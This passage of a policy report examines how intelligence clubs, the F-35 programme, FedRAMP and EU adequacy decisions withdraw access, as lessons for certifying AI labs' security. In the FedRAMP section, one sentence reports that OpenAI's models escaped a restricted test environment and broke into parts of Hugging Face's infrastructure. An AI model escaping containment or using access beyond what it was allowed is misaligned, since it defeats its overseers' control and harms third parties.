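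Individual services also decided for themselves what to share with Austria. According to press reports in April 2019, Britain and the Netherlands were heavily restricting what they sent. A New York Times report quoted by NEOS said Gridling had told a closed hearing that services in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Germany feared leaks to Russia. These decisions required no vote, and Austria had no court or regulator to appeal to.

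#### The audit

The Club sent inspectors to Vienna on 13 February 2019, almost a year after the raid. An officer from Britain's MI5 led the team, which also included members of the Swiss, German and Latvian services. The newspaper Österreich printed their 25-page report that November. *Leaked report reveals security risks at the Austrian security service BVT* (2019), an article on the specialist blog Electrospaces, describes its contents.

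The inspectors' main complaint was that the BVT's only internal network was connected to the internet and had no accreditation for classified information at any level. Vindobona's *Security Gaps in the Austrian Secret Service* adds that hackers could in theory have used it to reach Poseidon, the Club's network. Staff could take phones into rooms where colleagues handled secret documents. One of the BVT's four antivirus programs came from the Russian company Kaspersky. Upper windows opened without setting off an alarm, and two people watched about 100 security cameras on two screens. The BVT re-vetted its staff every three years and could withdraw someone's clearance, but it had never done so.

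Most of these faults had nothing to do with the raid, and some must have been there for years while partners continued to share intelligence. This suggests that the Club either did not check its members often or did not act on what it found. The inspectors went to Vienna because of a scandal, and they might not have visited a service that had similar faults but no scandal.

The inspection also created a new risk by producing a list of the BVT's weaknesses, which the newspaper then published. *Secret document Club de Berne criticises member in Austria for possible extremism* (2019) reports that the police director investigating the affair wanted to find the leaker first. A club that inspected AI labs would produce similar lists and would have to guard them almost as carefully as the model weights.

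#### Was it decertification?

NEOS gives three reasons for the partners' loss of trust: the seizure of their data, the presence in government of the Russia-friendly Freedom Party, and that party's links to far-right groups. The BVT could perhaps have addressed the first by recovering the data and securing its network, but it could do nothing about the other two. Those became less pressing in May 2019 because the government collapsed and the Freedom Party left office, not because the BVT had tightened its security.

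The restrictions started months before the inspection, so they were not a response to its findings, though the inspection may have made them harder to lift. The public record does not show that the Club ever told Austria what it had to fix to regain access.

Austria did change its conduct, replacing the BVT with a new service, the DSN, in December 2021, nearly four years after the raid. It is uncertain how much of this the partners caused. *BVT a lot of power no trust and too little control*, by the Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works, mentions the Club's audit but attributes the reform to the parliamentary inquiry and the terrorist attack in Vienna on 2 November 2020. Janes, the defence publisher, also links the proposed reforms to failures that the attack exposed. Ten days after the attack, the government announced that it would separate intelligence work from police work, partly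 to keep foreign partners' information from ending up in criminal cases, the same problem that had alarmed the partners in 2018. The attack probably explains the timing of the reform, and the partners' complaints help to explain its design.

The evidence that trust has returned comes mostly from Austria. The DSN's first annual report, *Verfassungsschutzbericht 2021*, called the confidence of international partners essential. The interior ministry later told the Austrian news agency APA that the DSN had become a "reliable partner" in Europe, VOL.AT reports. At its fifth anniversary, the service counted more than ten foiled terrorist attacks, according to Vindobona's *From the BVT Crisis to New Strength* (2026), though that number doesn't measure how much foreign services now share. The national audit office, however, found counterintelligence in key ministries severely understaffed, according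 to Vindobona's *Court of Auditors Sounds the Alarm* (2026).

The partners' fears of Russia had some basis. In May 2026 a Vienna court sentenced Egisto Ott, a former BVT chief inspector, to four years and one month in prison for espionage, abuse of office and other offences. He has appealed. News.at's *Weitere Anklage gegen Egisto Ott* (2026) reports that prosecutors have since charged him and his former superior, Martin Weiss, with passing secret information about the service to a journalist in 2017. The material was a dossier that, according to *Causa BVT* (Lindorfer, 2026), set off the 2018 raid. If the prosecutors are right, two insiders helped cause the collapse in trust, and inspecting windows and networks would not have stopped them.

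The harm to the Club is hard to estimate. It lost some of the BVT's contributions, but Austria's military intelligence service, the HNaA, stepped in as a contact for foreign partners. This limited the loss and probably also made the exclusion easier for Austria.

### New Zealand and Turkey

New Zealand lost access to American intelligence over its anti-nuclear policy, which was unconnected with how well it kept secrets. In February 1985, David Lange's government refused a visit by an American destroyer because Washington would not say whether it carried nuclear weapons. The United States soon cancelled joint exercises and cut the intelligence it supplied. In August 1986 it suspended its defence commitments to New Zealand under ANZUS, their treaty with Australia. New Zealand responded by putting its anti-nuclear policy into law in 1987, and the law is still in force.

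The break was less complete than it appeared. Nicky Hager, a journalist who interviewed New Zealand intelligence staff for his book *Secret Power* (1996), found that cooperation on intercepted communications had continued throughout. New Zealand opened a satellite interception station in 1989. According to a US diplomatic cable that WikiLeaks released in 2010, full intelligence sharing resumed in 2009, more than twenty years after the break, though the United States had not gotten the change it wanted. This was revocation, not decertification, but it shows how an alliance can punish a member publicly while still receiving the contributions it values most.

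Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme did concern security. Turkey was helping to pay for and build the American-led stealth fighter when it agreed in 2017 to buy the S-400, a Russian air defence system. US officials feared that Russia would use the S-400's radar to learn how to detect the aircraft. In April 2019 they stopped delivering F-35 equipment to Turkey, and in June they gave it until the end of July to abandon the purchase. The first S-400 parts arrived on 12 July, and five days later the White House announced that Turkey could not remain in the programme.

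Turkey's case is more like decertification than New Zealand's because the condition was clear and Turkey knew it in advance. However, the US government set the condition after Turkey had joined the programme, and applied it to a purchase rather than to Turkey's handling of the programme's secrets. The other partner countries had little say.

The United States ended Turkey's access quickly because it still held the most important things. It kept Turkey's first aircraft, which were in Arizona, where Turkish pilots were training, but it could not take back what Turkish engineers had learned from making parts.

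Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's head of procurement, said that Turkey would lose more than $9 billion in expected work on the F-35, while replacing its suppliers would cost the United States between $500 million and $600 million. Even allowing for the difference between revenue and profit, the expulsion probably hurt Turkey much more than it hurt the program's other members. But it didn't change Turkey's conduct, and at the end of 2025 Turkey still had its S-400s and was negotiating to return. The expulsion also took longer than the announcement suggested, because Turkish firms made more than 900 parts for the aircraft and the Pentagon let some of their contracts run until 2022.

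### Huawei and Britain's reversal

In 2019 and 2020, the United States threatened to share less intelligence with its allies to influence which telephone equipment they bought. American officials argued that China could force Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, to help it spy on or disrupt 5G mobile networks. In February 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said that the United States would not be able to share information with countries that put Huawei equipment in critical systems.

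Britain is a useful test of this threat because it made two different decisions within six months. In January 2020 it excluded Huawei from the most sensitive parts of its 5G networks but allowed it to supply up to 35 per cent of the rest. That month Andrew Parker, the head of MI5, told the Financial Times that he had no reason to think the decision would harm intelligence sharing with the United States. In July the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordered companies to remove what they already had by the end of 2027.

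The American threat had been public for almost a year before the January decision, so it had not been enough on its own to bring about a ban. The main change between the two decisions was a US export rule of 15 May 2020, which restricted foreign chip makers from using American technology to make chips that Huawei had designed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that Huawei would have to switch to unfamiliar components, and that the Centre could no longer be confident of managing the risks. Ministers gave this assessment as the reason for the ban.

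Ministers also had political reasons to change their minds. In March, 38 Conservative MPs had rebelled over Huawei, and China imposed a new security law on Hong Kong two weeks before the July decision. The Observer reported that British officials had privately told Huawei the ban was partly "geopolitical", and that Britain might reconsider it if Donald Trump lost that year's election. A technical explanation was convenient for a government that did not want to seem to be taking orders from Washington.

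The chip rule nevertheless explains the timing better than the intelligence threat does. It made Huawei's equipment a worse purchase whatever Britain thought of American warnings, and the United States could impose it without giving up any British intelligence. Cutting off Britain would have deprived the United States of one of its best sources, so the threat failed the credibility condition, and there is no public evidence that the United States carried it out. Complying was also expensive for Britain, whose government estimated that its restrictions on Huawei would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

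### The disputes of 2025

Three reports of curtailed sharing in 2025 attracted attention, and none of them describes a decertification.

| Supplier and recipient | What reportedly changed | Best public evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States to Ukraine, March | The supplier paused intelligence for about a week | The CIA's director confirmed the pause, and a joint statement announced its end | Pressure to negotiate with Russia |
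| Netherlands to United States, October | The supplier withheld some information, case by case | The heads of both Dutch services, in an interview with de Volkskrant | Fear of political misuse and human rights violations |
| Britain to United States, November | The supplier stopped passing on information about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean | CNN, citing unnamed sources; the US secretary of state called the story false | Belief that US strikes on the boats were illegal |

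The Ukrainian case shows how fast a supplier can act when the recipient depends on a service. During the pause, the satellite company Maxar disabled Ukrainian accounts on a US government system that supplied the company's images. On 11 March, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States lifted the pause the same day. The pressure won a diplomatic concession, but Ukraine could not have avoided the pause by guarding its secrets better.

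In the other two disputes, smaller allies restricted what they sent to the strongest member of the group. They worried about how it would use the information, rather than whether it could protect the information from theft. They could also limit what they withheld. Withholding reports about boats leaves the rest of an alliance in place, whereas suspending the whole relationship would have greatly harmed Britain. A supplier of AI models could similarly withdraw one dangerous capability from an ally and leave the rest available.

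### What secrecy does to the evidence

A service can lose access without knowing it. The head of the BVT's extremism unit told the inquiry that she could not know what she was missing if nobody sent it to her. Another officer said information still arrived, but colleagues compared it to hearing that the weather was nice. A count of messages or meetings would have missed much of this decline in quality. The chancellor and interior minister repeatedly denied there was a problem.

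The cases that become public are also an unrepresentative sample. Outsiders learned of Austria's exclusion through a police raid, a misdirected message, a leaked audit and an inquiry whose members wanted to embarrass the government. They learned about New Zealand and Turkey because Washington wanted to make a point. If a service privately warned a partner about its computer network and the partner fixed it, there would probably be no story. The public record therefore likely contains too many political quarrels and too few cases where the threat of a cutoff led a partner to fix its security. It must also omit quiet cuts that achieved nothing, so nobody can calculate a reliable success rate from it.

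Secrecy also makes the sanction less useful. A partner that does not notice a cut in intelligence has no reason to improve, and other members never see the kind of example that made warnings more effective in Cinyabuguma and colleagues' experiment. A quiet cut still protects the supplier's future secrets as well as an announced one does, and it avoids a diplomatic row.

Unlike intelligence services, the industry-led certification body that Mitch and colleagues outline for AI labs would list certified firms in a public registry and disclose failures to comply. This would give other labs a reason to take the rules seriously, but a detailed notice could also help thieves find a lab's weaknesses. The body could reduce that danger by announcing at once that a lab had lost its certificate, but withholding details of the weakness until the lab had fixed it.

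## FedRAMP: administrative records of a certification programme

FedRAMP already publicises failures much as an AI certification body might. It keeps a public list of certified cloud services, and each service's page shows whether the provider is working to fix a failing. It also publishes its rules, deadlines and test results, which makes its routine work far easier to follow than an intelligence service's. It publishes much less about what happens to providers that fail.

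RAND researchers have proposed extending FedRAMP to AI developers. Some AI companies already take part, including Perplexity and Cursor, whose services FedRAMP listed as newly added in November 2026. But FedRAMP exists to protect the federal information that agencies put into a cloud service. Its certificate is not designed to show how well a provider guards its own secrets, such as model weights.

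### How a service gains certification

Most certified services came through a route called Rev5, named after the fifth revision of the government's catalogue of security controls. A provider first finds a federal agency that wants its service, much as a company needs a sponsor for a facility clearance. The provider documents how it meets each required control, and an outside assessor tests the controls and writes a report. If the agency accepts the remaining risk, it issues an authority to operate (ATO), which is that agency's own permission to use the service. FedRAMP reviews the same documents and grants the certification.

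Other agencies can reuse the documents, but each has to issue its own authorization to operate (ATO). The *FSCAC July 27 2026 public meeting agenda and minutes* (2026) confirms this. It is the record of a federal advisory committee on cloud security, from the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP. By that meeting, agencies had reported 3,320 active ATOs for 590 certified services, an average of 5.6 each, but some services had hundreds and others had one or none.

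FedRAMP is replacing Rev5 with a route called 20x, which it opened to all providers in the summer of 2026. Under 20x, providers go to FedRAMP first, and agencies then make their own decisions. In *Propelling Change* (2026), FedRAMP promises that providers will show their security through more measurable and reusable evidence, which in practice means more automated data and fewer long documents. By mid-November, 39 of the 559 services FedRAMP listed as certified had come through 20x. The old agency route closes on 11 June 2027, according to Executive Gov.

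### Who checks the provider

Each provider chooses and pays its own assessor. This creates a conflict of interest, as in the auditing of company accounts, because an assessor known for unfavourable assessments may struggle to find new clients. FedRAMP decides which assessors to recognise and lists each one's clients on its website. It considered making providers report what their assessments cost but dropped the proposal in February 2026, so outsiders still cannot see how much money is at stake.

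Even an honest assessor can reach the wrong conclusion. US prosecutors have indicted a former employee of the consulting company Accenture, alleging that she made false statements about the security of its cloud platform to help it win and keep federal contracts. The investigative news organisation ProPublica reports that they also accuse her of trying to "influence and obstruct" the company's assessors. GSA told ProPublica that credible evidence of materially false statements goes to investigative authorities. Prosecution may deter people from lying, but agencies may have relied on the false statements for years before it happens.

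After certification, the assessor normally returns once a year. Between visits, most Rev5 providers scan their own systems every month for vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit) and share the results with the agencies that use those systems. Providers collect most of this continuous monitoring data themselves, so for eleven months of the year the arrangement is fairly close to self-attestation.

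### From a missed email to revocation

The best-documented enforcement in FedRAMP's history concerns email. In 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an emergency directive, and FedRAMP's messages about it did not reach providers because their inboxes and ticketing systems were in poor order. Rules in effect since 5 January 2026 therefore require every provider to maintain an inbox for urgent security messages. FedRAMP tests these inboxes each quarter with a message that asks for "a simple human response".

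FedRAMP announced the penalties in advance and made them harsher in stages. From March 2026, it could publicly name a provider that failed. From May, it could remove the provider's service from its list, and from July it could also refuse to relist the service for three months.

FedRAMP's *Testing Readiness* (2026) reports that a fifth of services never replied to the March test. The response rate was 88 per cent for high-impact services, which hold the data whose loss would do the most damage, and 77 per cent for moderate-impact ones. By July almost all services were replying.

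| | March 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services tested | 635 | 662 |
| Services that replied | About 508 (80%) | 652 (98.5%) |
| Services that did not reply | About 127 | 10 |
| Stage of enforcement | Grace period still running | Grace period over |

This is a large change in conduct in four months, and the approach of real penalties probably explains part of it. Without a comparison group, it is uncertain whether penalties explain all of it. The March test would also have alerted many providers to a broken inbox, and in July FedRAMP sent four reminders within a week, searched its files for other addresses and asked agencies to contact the providers that had not replied.

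FedRAMP was also more lenient than it had threatened to be. FedRAMP's *Emergency Test* (2026), the message that began the July test, warned that providers that did not respond would have their certification revoked and be removed from the list. Instead, FedRAMP let the ten that did not respond submit corrective action plans, which they had to complete by 31 August. A provider that sent no plan would still keep its certification until 5 August, 29 days after the first email.

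FedRAMP was more lenient with providers that had replied late. They also had to submit plans, but FedRAMP told only the agencies about their failings and promised not to name them publicly if they met the deadline. This is a graduated sanction of the kind Ostrom observed, with public naming reserved for providers that do not cooperate.

On 17 July, five days before it named the ten, FedRAMP introduced a status between good standing and revocation called "FedRAMP Certified (In Remediation)". A service with this status keeps its certification, but every potential customer can see that something is wrong. A separate label shows whether the provider is working under a corrective action plan, and a dated history records each change. The remediation status is a credible penalty because no agency has to stop using the service, but it also lets a provider with existing contracts carry on as before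 while it fixes the problems.

#### What happened to the ten

At least two of the ten services kept their certification. FedRAMP listed CGI Federal's Momentum Enterprise Suite as still certified on 2 September and OpenWater Awards as still certified on 6 October. Both dates fall after the 31 August deadline for repairs, so the two providers probably submitted plans and completed them.

FedRAMP has made no general announcement about the other eight. Its change log, which FedRAMP had updated through 16 November, contains no revocations. That is weak evidence that none took place, because FedRAMP now records status changes on each service's own page and could end a certification without announcing it anywhere else.

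#### What an inbox test can show

The July test measured whether providers monitor their email. FedRAMP says the most common mistake is an inbox that rejects messages from outside the company, which is a small configuration error. It matters in an emergency, but passing the test doesn't show that a provider has good security, and a very secure provider could fail because its spam filter is too strict.

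Replying to an email is also close to the easiest thing to enforce with a threat of expulsion. In the compliance model, *c* is a few minutes of work and *q*, the chance of detecting a failure, is almost 1 because a missing reply is obvious, so nearly any credible penalty should be enough. The rise from 80 to 98.5 per cent therefore shows that FedRAMP can reach its members and get them to do something easy, but not that the same threat would make a provider rebuild an insecure network. Rebuilding might cost millions of dollars, and an assessor might never notice that it was necessary.

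FedRAMP also used its tests to ask about security, but it had to rely on what providers reported. In March, 98 per cent of respondents said they knew about a new rule requiring secure configuration guides, and 91 per cent said they already met it. In July, the form asked providers to confirm that they would adopt a much more demanding set of rules by December.

### The vulnerability deadline

Those rules concern how quickly providers find and deal with vulnerabilities, and they become mandatory on 7 December 2026. They will test how well decertification enforces requirements that are much closer to actual security.

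The rules replace routine monthly scanning with continuous work that puts the most dangerous flaws first. For each flaw, a provider must judge whether an attacker could reach it over the internet and exploit it. The provider must assume that attackers can automate the exploit unless it has evidence that they cannot. If attackers are known to be using a flaw, the provider must fix it within CISA's time limits unless there is a valid technical reason not to. For other flaws, it can reduce the danger first, for instance by disconnecting the affected part from the internet. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* also requires providers to report the status of flaws likely to affect federal customers.

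FedRAMP had planned to make the rules mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. On 10 June 2026 CISA ordered federal agencies to speed up their own repairs, and within a week FedRAMP (2026) brought its dates forward to match. A provider that is not ready on 7 December can keep its certification under a corrective action plan, and FedRAMP will notify all agencies. FedRAMP says that after 7 March 2027 it will revoke the certification of every service that does not follow the rules.

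Nine months from announcement to revocation is fast for government procurement but very slow compared with an attack. During that time, agencies will keep using services that rely on the older monthly scans, which FedRAMP now calls insufficient.

Some companies have objected that they lack the resources to fix exploitable flaws within days. Pete Waterman, FedRAMP's director, replied that such companies should not be allowed to sell to federal agencies, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026). He spoke after OpenAI's models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. That incident strengthened his argument that defenders need to react faster than people can.

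Whether FedRAMP will act on this depends on how many providers miss the deadline. If a tenth of the 559 certified services missed it, FedRAMP would have to revoke about 56 certifications in one day or find a reason for another extension. The government could not easily replace that many services at once, so a late provider would be less likely to lose its certification if many others were late too. Providers that expect many others to be late therefore have less reason to hurry.

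Nobody outside the programme can yet tell how large the group is, because FedRAMP had published no migration figures by mid-November. On 10 November, less than four weeks before the rules take effect, FedRAMP announced in a notice (number 0017) that it would use its next inbox test to collect information on providers' progress. The first figures will be the providers' own reports, so they will show how many companies say they have changed their methods.

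### The missing count of revocations

The probability that FedRAMP will expel a provider it has caught (*r* in the compliance model) is unknown. Its log from January 2025 to mid-November 2026 records new rules, pilots and a mini-game, but no revocation for any reason. The public notices it began issuing in February 2026 do not include a count of earlier ones.

Comparing totals does not show how many services left between July and November. The advisory committee heard in July that FedRAMP had tracked 590 certified services, while the public list showed 559 in mid-November, even though FedRAMP had granted new certifications in between. Some services may have left, or the July number may have included services that were already gone.

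Services can leave FedRAMP for reasons unrelated to security. A company may discontinue a product, or lose the only agency that used it. In January 2026, FedRAMP (2026) proposed a temporary route to certification without a sponsor, to help providers that had unexpectedly lost their agency sponsors the year before. When certification depends on a sponsor, a careful provider can lose its place because a customer's budget changed. A useful count of departures would have to separate these cases from decertifications, and put providers that withdrew because they expected to fail in a third category.

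### Microsoft's GCC High

Expelling some of the ten services FedRAMP named in July would have little effect on most of the government. FedRAMP's *Knightscope Autonomous Security Robot (Knightscope ASR)* recorded a single agency authorization for the service that runs Knightscope's security robots, and no reuse by other agencies. The page for CGI's Momentum also shows one authorization. FedRAMP also named well-known companies, among them Accenture Federal Services, Forcepoint and Aruba Networks, so size does not protect a provider from being named publicly over problems with its email.

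Wide use across the government may protect a provider from more serious consequences. GCC High is a set of Microsoft cloud services that the government uses for some of its most sensitive unclassified information. In March 2026, ProPublica published an investigation into how it had gained authorisation. Federal reviewers had tried for nearly five years to verify how Microsoft protected that information, and had failed. Kiteworks' *The Federal Government Just Told You Its Cloud Security Process Is Broken*, a summary by a company that sells its own security products, reports 480 hours of review and 18 technical deep dives. By this account, FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway because it was already too embedded across the government to reject.

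The reviewers could not tell whether GCC High was secure. But a programme that certifies security on the basis of evidence should presumably refuse when the evidence is missing, and a small provider with no federal customers would have had little to bargain with after five years of unanswered questions. One case cannot show how FedRAMP treats large companies in general, but this is the clearest example in FedRAMP's record of an indispensable member.

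The GCC High case was an application for certification, not a decertification, but under the Rev5 route the two can be hard to separate. The committee's minutes note that an agency's ATO often came before the FedRAMP certification, so agencies could already be using a service when FedRAMP assessed it. Refusing such a service would have much the same effect as decertifying it, because the agencies would have to move their data elsewhere. The new 20x route puts certification first, which should make it easier to refuse new services, but it does not address services that agencies already rely on.

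Dependence also grows with time. According to the figures given to the committee, 216 services that mostly gained certification in 2020 or earlier held 2,057 active ATOs, or about 9.5 each. The 374 newer services held 1,255, or about 3.4 each. If those numbers are roughly right, removing an older service would, on average, be almost three times as disruptive as removing a newer one, measured by the number of agency decisions to be revisited. A club that wants to be able to expel members would do well to set strict conditions early, before others depend on those members.

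FedRAMP's redesigned public list adds the history of each certification but omits the name of the authorizing agency, the dates of annual assessments and the figures on reuse, which the old list included. Outsiders such as rival providers and journalists can now see more easily that a service is in trouble, but they will find it harder to track who depends on it and would suffer if it lost its certification.

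### Staff and independence

FedRAMP decides on certification and revocation without needing a court or a vote of its members. It does not compete with the companies it judges, which is an advantage over a body run by AI labs. But it is part of the government, which is also the customer that would be harmed by losing an important service. FedRAMP is therefore less detached than a court would be, as the GCC High decision illustrates.

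The programme has also been short of people and time. FedRAMP (2025) says it was "operating in crisis" in autumn 2024. Final authorizations were taking more than a year and sometimes nearly two. The interagency board that used to grant many of them had unexpectedly shut down for almost a year. Only a little more than 350 services had completed the process in 13 years.

In March 2025 the head of the GSA unit that oversees FedRAMP told employees that he would halve the unit's workforce. Briefly's *GSA backs off planned layoffs within its technology team after court order* reports that the unit later withdrew layoff notices it had sent to two of its offices. It is unclear how many people FedRAMP itself lost. Its delays began before the 2025 staff cuts, so the cuts cannot have caused all of them.

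The programme has since been certifying services much faster. It told the committee that it had certified 140 in the previous year and 79 in the current one by late July. It planned to expand to about 43 employees in fiscal year 2026, according to GovWhitePapers. Even then, there would be 13 certified services for each employee, and the same staff also have to write rules, review applications and run the new route. They can email every provider in an afternoon but cannot investigate many of them closely, since the 480 hours spent on GCC High alone would occupy one full-time reviewer for twelve weeks.

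Hiring has gone badly too. MeriTalk's *FedRAMP Director Placed on Administrative Leave* reports that FedRAMP wanted to recruit 15 specialists for two-year terms. Waterman said GSA's personnel office had reviewed only military veterans' applications. He complained on LinkedIn that the preference for veterans was "brutally unfair when taken to the extreme", and GSA put him on leave in late July. MeriTalk reports that he returned on 27 August.

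He was therefore away on 4 August, when the ten providers' plans were due. The notice required them to copy their replies to his email address. Nothing suggests that his absence saved any provider from revocation. But a regime that may have to expel powerful companies should not depend so heavily on one official whom a parent agency can suspend over an unrelated dispute.

### What a provider loses with its certification

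When FedRAMP revokes a certification, the service can stay in use, because each agency then has to decide whether to withdraw its own ATO. An agency that needs the service may accept the risk, at least until it finds a replacement. In the committee's figures, 57 per cent of active ATOs had no fixed expiry date, and agencies do not consistently tell FedRAMP when they end one. So nobody can say how long federal data would remain with a provider after revocation, although FedRAMP can say exactly when the certification would end.

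Decertifying a cloud provider differs from expelling Turkey from the F-35 programme, where the United States kept the aircraft. The provider already holds its customers' information and has to keep the service secure until the last agency has left. Having just lost its federal business, it may not assign its best engineers to that work.

Providers also have ways to sell to the government without a certificate. In July 2026, the Department of Veterans Affairs said that a company did not need an existing FedRAMP certification to win one of its cloud contracts (Edwards, 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*), though the company may still need an authorisation before it handles the department's data. Agencies can also authorise services through their own internal processes. Two members of the advisory committee wanted to know why agencies choose these alternatives.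 Waterman warned that some known uses of certified services were also missing from FedRAMP's data.

The more agencies buy this way, the less a provider has to fear from decertification. There is no public count of the uncertified services in federal use. Rex Booth, another member of the committee, suggested comparing agencies' system inventories with their overlapping authorizations to find duplicated work. The same comparison could also show how much of the federal market a provider would lose if it were decertified.

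## EU adequacy decisions: court rulings that withdrew access

In European data protection, an independent court can end access even when the officials who granted it would prefer to keep it, whereas FedRAMP itself decides whether to expel a provider that federal agencies depend on. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has twice struck down an arrangement that thousands of companies were using to send personal data to the United States. Both times, the main problem was American intelligence agencies' access to the data.

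EU law generally forbids companies from sending personal data outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) without a legal basis. The simplest basis is an adequacy decision, an EU finding that a country protects personal data well enough for companies to send it there much as they would within the EU.

### How Article 45 works

Under Article 45 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016), the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides whether a country's data protection is adequate. It has to consider the country's surveillance and security laws as well as its privacy laws, whether people can enforce their rights there, and whether an independent authority supervises compliance. It can approve a whole country or only part of one. The American approval covers only companies that sign up to a set of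 privacy principles.

In *Maximillian Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner* (2015), usually called Schrems I, the CJEU held that a country's data protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, though not identical, and must work in practice. EU law had required "adequate" protection since 1995 without defining the term, so the Commission approved the United States in 2000 under a vaguer standard than the one the court later applied.

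The Commission must monitor each approved country continuously and review its decision at least every four years. If it finds that protection is no longer adequate, Article 45 requires it to repeal, amend or suspend the decision as far as necessary, and then talk to the country about a remedy. In urgent cases it can act immediately. A repeal is not retroactive, and companies can still use other legal routes to send data.

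Only the CJEU can declare an adequacy decision invalid. National data protection authorities must follow a decision until the CJEU does so, but they must also investigate complaints about it. An authority that finds a complaint convincing must take it to a national court, which can refer the question to the CJEU. One person can therefore start the process, and Max Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, has done so twice.

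### Safe Harbor

The first American arrangement, Safe Harbor, relied on self-attestation. Companies publicly promised to follow its principles, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could act against those that broke their promise.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much data American intelligence agencies were collecting. *Institutionalizing personal data protection in times of institutional distrust* (Azoulai, 2016) recounts that the EU took no immediate legal action in response to the outrage, though the Commission began a review. That November the Commission reported that US authorities could use Europeans' data beyond what national security strictly required, and that Europeans had no legal means of redress, but it left Safe Harbor in force.

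Schrems had complained in June 2013 to the data protection commissioner in Ireland, where Facebook's European business was based. The commissioner refused to investigate, so Schrems went to court, and on 6 October 2015 the CJEU declared Safe Harbor invalid.

The Safe Harbor principles bound companies but not the US government, and companies had to disregard them whenever they conflicted with national security requirements. The Commission had made no finding that American law limited the resulting interference with Europeans' rights or protected them against it. The CJEU cited the Commission's own 2013 reports in support. It ruled that the Commission had approved the United States without establishing that it met the adequacy standard, but did not rule that American surveillance was unlawful.

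The judges did not reject self-certification in principle, but they said its reliability depends on effective ways to detect and punish violations. The same condition would apply to AI labs that vouch for their own security.

The ruling came more than two years after Schrems's complaint. It took effect immediately, but national authorities said they would not begin coordinated enforcement until the end of January 2016.

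### Privacy Shield

The Commission approved a replacement, Privacy Shield, in July 2016. The US government gave written assurances about surveillance and created an Ombudsperson in the State Department to handle Europeans' complaints. Schrems revised his complaint, and on 16 July 2020 the CJEU struck down Privacy Shield too.

This time the judges examined American law in detail. In the CJEU's *Case C-311/18* (2020), or Schrems II, they found three main defects:

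- Under Section 702, a US law on collecting foreigners' communications, a special court approved whole surveillance programmes each year without checking whether agencies were targeting the right individuals. The law set no limits to protect people outside the United States.
- Under Executive Order 12333, agencies could collect data in bulk on its way to the United States without any review by a judge. A 2014 presidential directive restrained both kinds of surveillance but gave Europeans no rights they could enforce in court.
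- The Ombudsperson reported to the Secretary of State, had no special protection against dismissal and could not issue orders that bound the intelligence agencies.

In its decision approving Privacy Shield, the Commission had already acknowledged that Europeans had no redress against some kinds of surveillance, but it concluded that the Ombudsperson made up for this.

The judges declined to keep Privacy Shield in force for a transitional period. They reasoned that there would be no legal vacuum because the GDPR allows some transfers without an adequacy decision.

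### The third arrangement and Latombe's challenge

President Biden issued Executive Order 14086 in October 2022. It required surveillance to be necessary and proportionate, and provided for a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints. The Commission approved the new arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. Verfassungsblog's *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (2026) notes that the European Parliament had advised against approval, though its advice was non-binding.

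Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's lower court, the General Court, to annul the approval. The court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. PPC Land's *EU court dismisses challenge to US data privacy framework in Latombe case* quotes the court's finding that only the Attorney General can dismiss the review court's judges, and only for cause. The General Court also accepted that agencies could collect data in bulk without prior authorisation, as long as judges could review the collection afterwards.

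Latombe appealed to the CJEU on 31 October 2025. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025), he makes four arguments:

1. The rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges do not make them independent.
2. The review court is not a tribunal "established by law", because it rests on an executive order.
3. Bulk collection requires prior approval by an independent authority.
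4. The President should not be able to add secretly to the permitted purposes of bulk collection.

The appeal was still awaiting a ruling on 19 November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). Latombe's defeat in the lower court is only limited evidence of how the appeal will end. Joe Jones, a privacy specialist quoted by Cross-Border Data Forum, says the CJEU has been willing to reverse its own advisers' conclusions in cases about international data transfers.

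The General Court also assessed American law as it stood in 2023, whereas the CJEU said in Schrems I that judges must take account of later events. The type of case may explain the difference. EU Law Analysis (2025) points out that Latombe asked for annulment directly, while Schrems's cases reached the CJEU as questions from a national court. The date matters because US oversight bodies have changed since 2023. In January 2025 the White House removed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which monitors intelligence agencies, and in March President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners.

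### Whether the rulings changed American conduct

| Arrangement | Approved | Court ruling | Time until the next approval | Main American concession in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | July 2000 | Invalid, October 2015 | 9 months | An Ombudsperson and written assurances |
| Privacy Shield | July 2016 | Invalid, July 2020 | Almost 3 years | Limits on surveillance and a review court |
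| Data Privacy Framework | July 2023 | Upheld, September 2025; appeal pending | – | – |

The order of events does not prove that the rulings caused the concessions. The United States had its own reasons to restrain surveillance after Snowden's disclosures, and the presidential directive of 2014 came before either ruling. But the United States is very unlikely to have created an Ombudsperson for Privacy Shield complaints if Safe Harbor had survived.

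The evidence is stronger for the second ruling, Schrems II, which probably did change American rules, although it took more than two years. Executive Order 14086, issued in 2022, addresses the defects the court identified almost point by point. It opens the review court only to people from countries that the Attorney General designates, and one condition of designation is that the country allows, or is expected to allow, commercial data transfers to the United States. The US government was openly offering legal protection in exchange for those transfers.

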